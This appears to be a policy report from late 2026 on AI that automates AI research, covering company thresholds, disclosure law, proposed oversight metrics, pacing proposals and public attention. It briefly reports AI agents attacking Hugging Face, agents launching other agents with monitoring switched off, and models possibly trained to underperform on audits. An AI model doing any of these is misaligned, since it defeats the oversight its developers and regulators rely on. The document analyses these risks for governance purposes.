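| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
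| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review, including for large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security still, and a safety review |

These thresholds differ widely. A company moving at twice its old speed could meet Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration, but it would have to move at five times its 2024 speed to meet OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number. But only OpenAI's upper threshold requires the company to stop. If a regulator heard that one company had crossed its threshold and another had not, the regulator would learn very little about which was further along.

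### From "may" to "have met"

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026, which covers February to July, rated the risk from automated research as low. METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed".

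Both of METR's conclusions can be right, because the threshold concerns the speed of progress and the risk rating concerns what the models could do at the time. Models can improve dangerously fast while their abilities are still limited, so an early warning is worth having, and it matters whether a company notices it in time.

METR had been harsher about the previous report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in February. Anthropic then planned changes, and METR reviewed them and expected the public version to reflect them. So an outside reviewer with no legal powers can get a company to correct its reasoning, at least when the company is willing.

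Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic prepared for its planned share sale that autumn. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed the statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

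The day before that last filing, Anthropic published a safety document in which it said its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. But the detailed rules on outside review apply to reports that cover a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says it has met the threshold without naming any such model. It's therefore unclear whether its next report will need the full procedure.

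Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The company's clearest warning therefore appeared in a document for investors, even though its policy is meant to warn the public. Securities law probably explains this better than safety policy does. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical techtrenches.dev post about Anthropic's safety promises, notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

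Anthropic also said in the 2 November filing that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article.

### The law on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant American law. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

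Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

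SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It doesn't count faster research as a risk in itself, so a company whose AI doubled the pace of its research wouldn't have to report this unless it came up in a risk assessment. The law also doesn't require a public report on a new model until the company makes the model available to others, so an internal model could do research for months before the company published a report on it.

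California's SB 813 centres on independent verification organisations, which assess AI developers. Pistillo and colleagues say that existing and proposed laws aim to establish such organisations, so it is too early to expect these organisations to do much checking.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It will add a second regulator but won't treat automated research very differently.

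In Europe, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models. Signatories send safety reports on these models to the European Commission's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The rules are again weakest on internal use, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. That exclusion might cover a model that a company keeps in-house to build its successors.

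### Emergency powers

None of these laws gives officials a clear way to step in if automated research goes wrong, but two bills before the US Congress would. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency authority, and the AI Kill Switch Act would do the same for the Secretary of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act would also require companies to publish safety frameworks. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have the Department of Energy develop containment protocols and contingency plans.

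An emergency order is only useful if officials know when to give it and what to switch off, so they would need that information before an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a containment plan might fail if it doesn't account for research that agents run from start to finish, where a threat could spread without any employee noticing.

For now, the federal government mostly relies on AI companies to cooperate. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, ETV Bharat reports. The government also has a programme that gives it 30 days' early access to new models, which can help to find and patch software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. But early access to a finished model reveals little about how much other models contributed to building it.

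### What companies could be made to report

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, responded with 23 recommendations. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, but thought the case that this would be dangerous rested more on qualitative arguments. They therefore looked for measures that would be worth having even if the danger never came.

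Only the first two recommendations are directly about disclosure. Companies should publish information on trends and risks in automated research, and Congress should require transparency about how they manage those risks, along with incident reports, whistleblower protection and published specifications of how models should behave. Much of the rest would give the government people and tools to use this information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, would get at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. Intelligence agencies would study foreign AI development and find ways to monitor computing power without other countries' cooperation.

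Apollo Research's proposal is narrower and more concrete. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal task force to write a reporting standard quickly, using measures such as these:

| Question | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| How quickly can people stop a misbehaving agent? | The time from the agent's action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a fix |
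| Which decisions stay with people? | A list, which might include large training runs, internal deployment and shutting agents down |
| Do people exercise their own judgement? | The share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that they reject |
| Do the limits hold? | Every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people |

A sudden rise in response time during a flood of alerts would itself be a warning to the government. The third measure is the best of the four, because experts in Anthropic's trial readily adopted an agent's view. A list of human decisions is of little use if people approve whatever the agent proposes. Airport screeners and American clinical laboratories already face tests of this kind. The laboratories must process samples with known results alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such tests probably make oversight look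 better than it is, since both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

RAND's forecasting report also recommends that companies adopt standard internal measures of automation, but mainly to improve forecasts. Forecasters want to know how much of the research AI does, while Apollo's proposal is meant for regulators, who also need to know whether anyone would catch a mistake. Both proposals would produce reports that nobody in government could evaluate without the staff that the Institute for Progress's plan would provide.

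### Trade secrets and paperwork

Companies object that disclosure would give away valuable methods and help rivals go faster, as Anthropic argued when it removed material from METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed-up. To address this objection, Pistillo and colleagues would let companies report to the government in confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his article on the METR assessment, goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. SB 53 already lets companies remove trade secrets from published documents, but they must explain the cuts in general terms and keep the full version for five years.

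Confidential reporting carries some risk, because a government office that held the secrets of every leading company would be an obvious target for spies. But Anthropic's policy requires it to share each complete risk report with at least 200 employees. If 200 people can read a report without seriously harming the company, a few officials with security clearances probably can too. The material a regulator needs might also be less sensitive than what METR saw. For instance, knowing the share of planted flaws that reviewers miss would not help a competitor train a better model.

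Another objection is that companies would produce a lot of documents that reveal little. Business Today gives an example from figures Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. In August, the company's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, or over 20,000 actions. The low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot, and readers can't tell which from the figure. If the company planted flaws, it would know how many the monitor should have caught.

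Long reports can still be useful. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worthwhile, but this one changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it could have kept quiet.

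A company that volunteers bad news also invites criticism that its quieter rivals avoid. A common legal standard would remove that disadvantage, which may be the best argument for one from a company's point of view. Fist and colleagues also want rules that don't systematically disadvantage cautious companies, but they warn against creating a regulator whose powers are easy to misuse.

### What a regulator still could not see

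Outside evaluators of AI depend on the companies for access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Bank examiners, by comparison, don't need a bank's permission to look at its books. The terms of access vary from one AI review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no cuts. For the November reviews, METR saw far more data and had the right to say when Anthropic had removed something. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff access much like an employee's. These are real improvements, but Anthropic could withdraw them.

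A regulator working from public documents and the summaries that SB 53 requires could not work out why Anthropic thinks it has met its threshold. Anthropic based this judgment on forecasts for future models, and METR says it was not allowed to publish such forecasts. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Outsiders also cannot check some of the companies' promises. Anthropic said on 30 November that it had delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

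A regulator with full access to a company's logs would miss whatever the company doesn't record. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring.

Even complete records would reveal an acceleration late, because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened. Anthropic admits that it recognized one acceleration only afterwards, despite having all its own data. A regulator who gets a summary every three months would find out later still. If research has doubled in speed, each summary would cover what used to be six months of progress.

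## Should the pace of automated AI research be limited, and could it be?

The US government could slow automated AI research at home fairly soon by limiting how companies use their chips and their newest models. Confirming that China was doing the same would be much harder, because better software leaves few visible traces. In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies said they wanted to "pace" the frontier, or deliberately limit how fast the most capable models improve. Their companies have since held back a few models and training runs, but nobody has shown that progress has slowed overall.

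### From June to November

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier AI development or pause it temporarily. It loosely modelled the idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company favoured a pause only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

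*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't call for a slowdown yet, so people could sign it while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is or when to act. Signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an early count of 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, and notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. The statement shows that many senior researchers want this effort, but these shares are too small to show what most employees think.

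On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slowdown now. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the July attack showed what a misaligned swarm of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's.
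2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. They can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

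Leaders of rival companies praised the essay but endorsed different measures. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let in evaluators too and said companies needn't wait for the exemption from competition law that Amodei had requested. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the essay to his July proposal for a standards body that would test models before release, according to Sharma (2026) in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Neither withholding abilities nor testing before release would stop a company from using a new model to build the next one.

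President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. On 29 September, however, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also signed, but seems to have taken no public position on pacing. In China, the Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

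Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law based on the idea. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait. Officials could also block training or internal use of a model that lacked adequate safeguards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

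### What a law could limit

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests several domestic rules. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group thinks the government could impose this with almost no preparation. The table lists the group's longer-term options and two other common proposals.

| Limit on | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
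|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training runs above a set size | Better methods get more out of a smaller run |
| Compute for experiments | At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities | A customer could generate training data and send it back |
| Agents' permission to do research | Only models at least nine months old may help build new ones | Auditors have to tell AI research from other work |
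| Releases | Companies hold back each new model for testing | Staff can still use the model to build the next one |
| Internal activity as a whole | Each company keeps its estimated risk below a ceiling | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

A lot of research improves both safety and capabilities, so auditors alone could not tell when a company was passing off capabilities research as safety work. The rule on publishing safety research discourages this, because anything a company publishes also helps its competitors. But companies may then avoid running safety experiments on their most secret methods, which are probably the ones most worth testing.

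A waiting period has more effect the faster AI improves itself. Suppose each model takes 90 days to help produce the next. A 14-day wait would make that 104 days and slow progress by 13%. If automation cut the 90 days to 14, the same wait would halve the pace, and a 90-day wait would cut it by 87%. These are upper limits, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. Someone who doubts an intelligence explosion will happen therefore gives up little by accepting the rule.

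Even supporters of pacing might accept a high risk ceiling. In an example from the AI Futures Project, each company could be allowed about a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies at that limit, the combined chance of a takeover would reach about 40% in 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk, but its example assumes a 75% chance of takeover at full speed.

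### The arguments for each policy

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. That is the strongest argument for a verified international slowdown, which would give everyone more time without changing who is ahead. The argument assumes that each side can catch the other cheating. If they can't, the honest side could fall behind and find out only when the other unveils a much stronger system. The New Indian Express describes a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader may pause while the follower speeds up. In the model, this stops when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off its chips doesn't have the same effect. That suggests Washington should share evidence of danger with Beijing, an idea that gets only one sentence in Amodei's first essay.

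Voluntary restraint can start before any treaty or law. The people who know a model best can stop its training the day they see a problem, and outside evaluators can confirm that they did. But this relies on rivals doing the same. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If releases continue at that pace, careful companies will lose customers and influence, and the industry will hardly slow down.

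Other critics would rather have rules against specific harms, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and make companies pay for damage they cause. Courts can recognise harms such as a hacked hospital, but nobody can measure the frontier, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. This approach also avoids giving one agency power over a whole industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei wants to align AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Rules against specific harms work if the harms come one at a time and are small enough to repair, but if people permanently lost control of AI, lawsuits might no longer be possible. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

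Some of the best arguments for speeding up come from Amodei himself. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every month of delay means more deaths that AI could have prevented. Trump's argument is about power, since a Chinese lead could outweigh any other consideration. Both arguments depend on the winner being able to control the AI it builds, because otherwise winning only determines which country loses control first.

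The race with China may also work differently from how Trump describes it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average by release date, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute. Because Chinese companies learn from American ones, faster American progress partly speeds up China too, and a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The estimate relies on scarce evidence about how much Chinese companies gain by training on American models' answers. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data they can harvest by 90–99%. If that lasts, China will progress more slowly, but an American slowdown will have less effect on its progress.

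Supporters of a halt think pacing only postpones disaster. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, says experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at anywhere from 2% to over 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge with odds like that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances until people can build superintelligence safely, and concedes that the treaty would give up America's lead and hurt industry and financial markets. A halt makes sense if careful work on gradually stronger models can't make them safe.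 If it can, a halt would delay the cures AI could bring and deprive safety researchers of the models they most need to study, while governments policed chips and research for decades.

### Plan A, step by step

In July the AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan for an international slowdown. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The main steps below draw on summaries by *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*:

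1. The United States and China agree to slow down and to regulate AI jointly.
2. They track 98.5% of AI chips, using audited data centres called "whitesites". Developing ways to check compliance without trusting the other side takes one to two years.
3. In the early 2030s, AI still improves rapidly, but under supervision.
4. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause at models as capable as human geniuses and use the time for alignment research.
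5. They then deploy millions of these models.
6. Once people are certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand over control to them.

The United States also pays its citizens a dividend as unemployment rises. Both countries keep AI progress reversible, partly through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which presumably means each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed.

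The tracked chips outnumber the remaining 1.5% by 66 to 1, but those remaining chips could still become dangerous as software improves. If methods became four times as efficient each year, which is Amodei's estimate for research done by people, then after three years the hidden chips could do roughly what all the tracked ones could do at the start. A small secret project might not improve its methods that fast by itself, but it could steal or copy them. Plan A therefore needs to restrict dangerous algorithm research as well as chips. It also assumes that about ten years will pass before anyone can build powerful AI on computers that inspectors can't track.

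The political problems may be harder to solve than the engineering ones. One reader commented that the plan seems to assume American leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028. The reader also wondered why a government that accepted that view would leave AI companies in private hands.

### Why software is harder to inspect

Satellites can spot large data centres, and inspectors can count the chips inside. Amodei suggests the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can count a rate of improvement. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks just like one where a model is answering users' questions. Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban faced a similar problem with underground tests, which other countries couldn't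 detect from a distance, so they left those tests out of the ban.

Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips are being used for. Under the AI Futures Project's domestic proposal, auditors with extensive access would check that compute reported as serving customers was actually used for that, interview whistleblowers, and test unreleased models. A company might train its model to do badly on those tests. To detect this, auditors could train the model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared, and have other AI systems search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

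None of this would reliably detect a good idea. A better training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher finds in a small experiment, or while doing permitted work such as making a model cheaper to run. The researcher can remember the method and share it elsewhere, and it then improves the output of every chip that uses it, including the hidden ones. A treaty can limit the experiments and agents that produce such ideas, but it can't stop people from knowing the ones already found.

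Countries may also be unwilling to let foreign inspectors see their best methods or military systems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Secrecy can hinder even inspections that companies have agreed to. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies haven't fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

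### What the companies did

When Amodei published the September essay, METR's staff were at Anthropic and were finding that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. The essay committed Anthropic only to letting evaluators in, so the faster pace doesn't mean he broke a promise. According to techtrenches.dev, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November.

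Anthropic's main concession is delaying its next big training run from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But a company that has progressed at double speed for a year has gained about twelve months of progress at the old rate. Stopping all its research for six weeks would cancel only about three of those months, and Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments. The time has still been useful. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

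OpenAI paused some training after the July incident. The Indian Express reports that the company stopped work on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September. Fortune (2026) reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic were both said to be working on more powerful models. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, according to Reuters. Giving up a product it had planned to sell is better evidence of restraint than any essay, but the delay was short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

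### Does a slowdown help the leader?

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race and so shouldn't set its speed. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of trying to get regulators to hold back its rivals. The timing of Anthropic's appeals also invites suspicion, because the company filed confidentially for its stock market listing days before the June call.

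Anthropic rejects the charge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for safety. He wants the law to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would spare most small companies. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply with the law. A company seeking easy rules for itself would probably not ask for either provision.

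A law could help or hurt the leading developer, depending mostly on what it limits. If it only delays releases, the leader can keep using its best model to build the next one while competitors wait to see it. Fixed shares of compute would tend to preserve the current ranking. A waiting period before new models can be used for internal research would slow the leader most, because it would have to leave the best model unused.

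## How much attention do the public and policymakers pay?

The public and policymakers now pay a lot of attention to AI, but little of it goes to AI that does AI research. Pollsters mostly ask about jobs, privacy, data centres or the pace of AI in general. Self-improving AI became a serious topic in American politics only in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation went viral. Congress has not yet passed a law about it.

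### Ways to measure attention

The clearest count comes from the United Nations, where 128 of the 194 statements in September's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, so the share rose from under 3% to about two thirds. But the count gives a passing mention the same weight as a long discussion, and it covers every aspect of AI.

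Other measures have their own problems:

| Measure | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|
| News stories | One agency report counts dozens of times if dozens of papers reprint it |
| Mentions in a legislature | Private briefings leave no public record |
| Bills | A bill on "frontier models" may cover automated research without naming it, and many bills have no chance of passing |
| Web searches | People look up what makes them curious, which may not be what worries them, and few would type "recursive self-improvement" |
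| Polls | People will answer questions about things they have never heard of |
| Research papers | Companies keep some of the most relevant work secret, and authors use many names for the subject |

### Before 2026

Fear of AI was common well before anyone in politics talked about automated research. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 US adults told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). That same month, the Senate discussed an AI regulator similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An open letter had recently asked companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its demand was about the power of new models and didn't cover the use of AI to build them.

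Specialists were already worried about automated AI research. Field and colleagues cite a declaration by AI scientists in Beijing that "no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". OpenAI and Anthropic had thresholds for it by the end of 2024, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers some risks from models that companies use only internally. But there was little research to draw on. Field and colleagues cite two earlier interview studies with AI researchers about automating their work, one with eight participants and the other with five.

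National politicians paid less attention. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) says members asked about government data in chatbots, fake pornographic images, energy use, and models that might refuse military orders. One asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", but AP's account doesn't describe anyone asking what happens when AI builds AI. In June, Jack Clark said that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*. This implies that most of them hadn't heard much about it yet. So it's fair to say that Congress neglected automated AI research before 2026, but not that AI companies or AI risk researchers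 did.

### A break-in and a resignation

Anthropic's June essay doesn't seem to have drawn more public attention to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a panel of US adults how much they had "heard, read, or seen" about AI. In February and March, 78% said at least a moderate amount. Between 16 June and 19 July, just after the essay, 76% did. The question is too broad to detect attention to a new idea within AI, and the survey ended before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

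The attack gave the warnings a concrete example. Then, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in the race to build self-improving systems, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Amodei called for a slowdown four days later.

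Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that within days, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI models. A policy adviser quoted in the article says this was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". That may be true of most, but academics had been at the House roundtable in April. The effect of the resignation is also hard to separate from that of the break-in, because Congress was in recess for much of the seven weeks between them and may have reacted to both when it came back.

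METR's November report on Anthropic led several forecasters to change their predicted dates, but all the polls described below predate it, so they can't show whether the public noticed.

### Washington

Congress has paid attention but has not agreed on what to do. In September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing, Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session, and senators worked on a bipartisan bill but had not published its text. The House had four legislative days left before the midterm campaign. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI.

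On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee that also oversees the District of Columbia and the census held a hearing on automated AI research. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. Kokotajlo gave the companies about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028, and warned that people would then depend on AI-written explanations to understand what was happening.

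President Trump held that AI needed no guardrail except "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Democrats will control Congress from next year and may get some Republican support for new rules, but AP expects passing them to be difficult (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Two hearings on whether the personal conduct of Nvidia's Jensen Huang had put advanced chips at risk of reaching China prompted the story. A count of AI hearings would include both, although neither was mainly about how companies build their models.

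### The United Nations, Europe and China

On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting, and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue spoke. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) opens with warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control.

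Most of the proposals were about AI safety in general. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman said companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned and monitored. Amodei came closest to discussing automated research when he warned that AI's capabilities could accelerate beyond developers' ability to control them.

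The governments disagreed over who should act. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France wanted an international framework, while the United States opposed a global regulator. The White House's Michael Kratsios said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, even though the two governments opposed each other's larger aims.

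Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency next year. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would hold talks with the leading AI labs and work with other countries on testing and early warning, according to the Ukrainian-language site irtafax.com. The EU's rules were already in force, so a count of new bills in 2026 would understate European officials' attention to AI.

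China's warnings first focused on political stability and cyberattacks, which its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited in a 13 September article calling for tighter control of AI. China was also accusing the United States of exaggerating the threat, according to *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. In November, however, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay isn't policy, but it refers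 to the feedback loop more directly than most of the reported speeches at the Security Council did.

Academic interest has also become more visible. One of the largest machine learning conferences scheduled a 2026 workshop called "AI with Recursive Self Improvement". This shows that the subject is respectable enough for a leading conference, but not that researchers are worried about it, since people can attend to learn how to build these systems.

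### Too fast, but compared with what?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they thought so before the summer of 2026. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed on 17–23 February held this view, while 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

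The Pew and AP-NORC results are hard to compare because AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for people who weren't sure. Among Pew's respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly". Concern may therefore have fallen slightly despite months of alarming news, even though the overall results look unchanged. Or unsure people may choose the middle answer when a poll doesn't let them say they're unsure.

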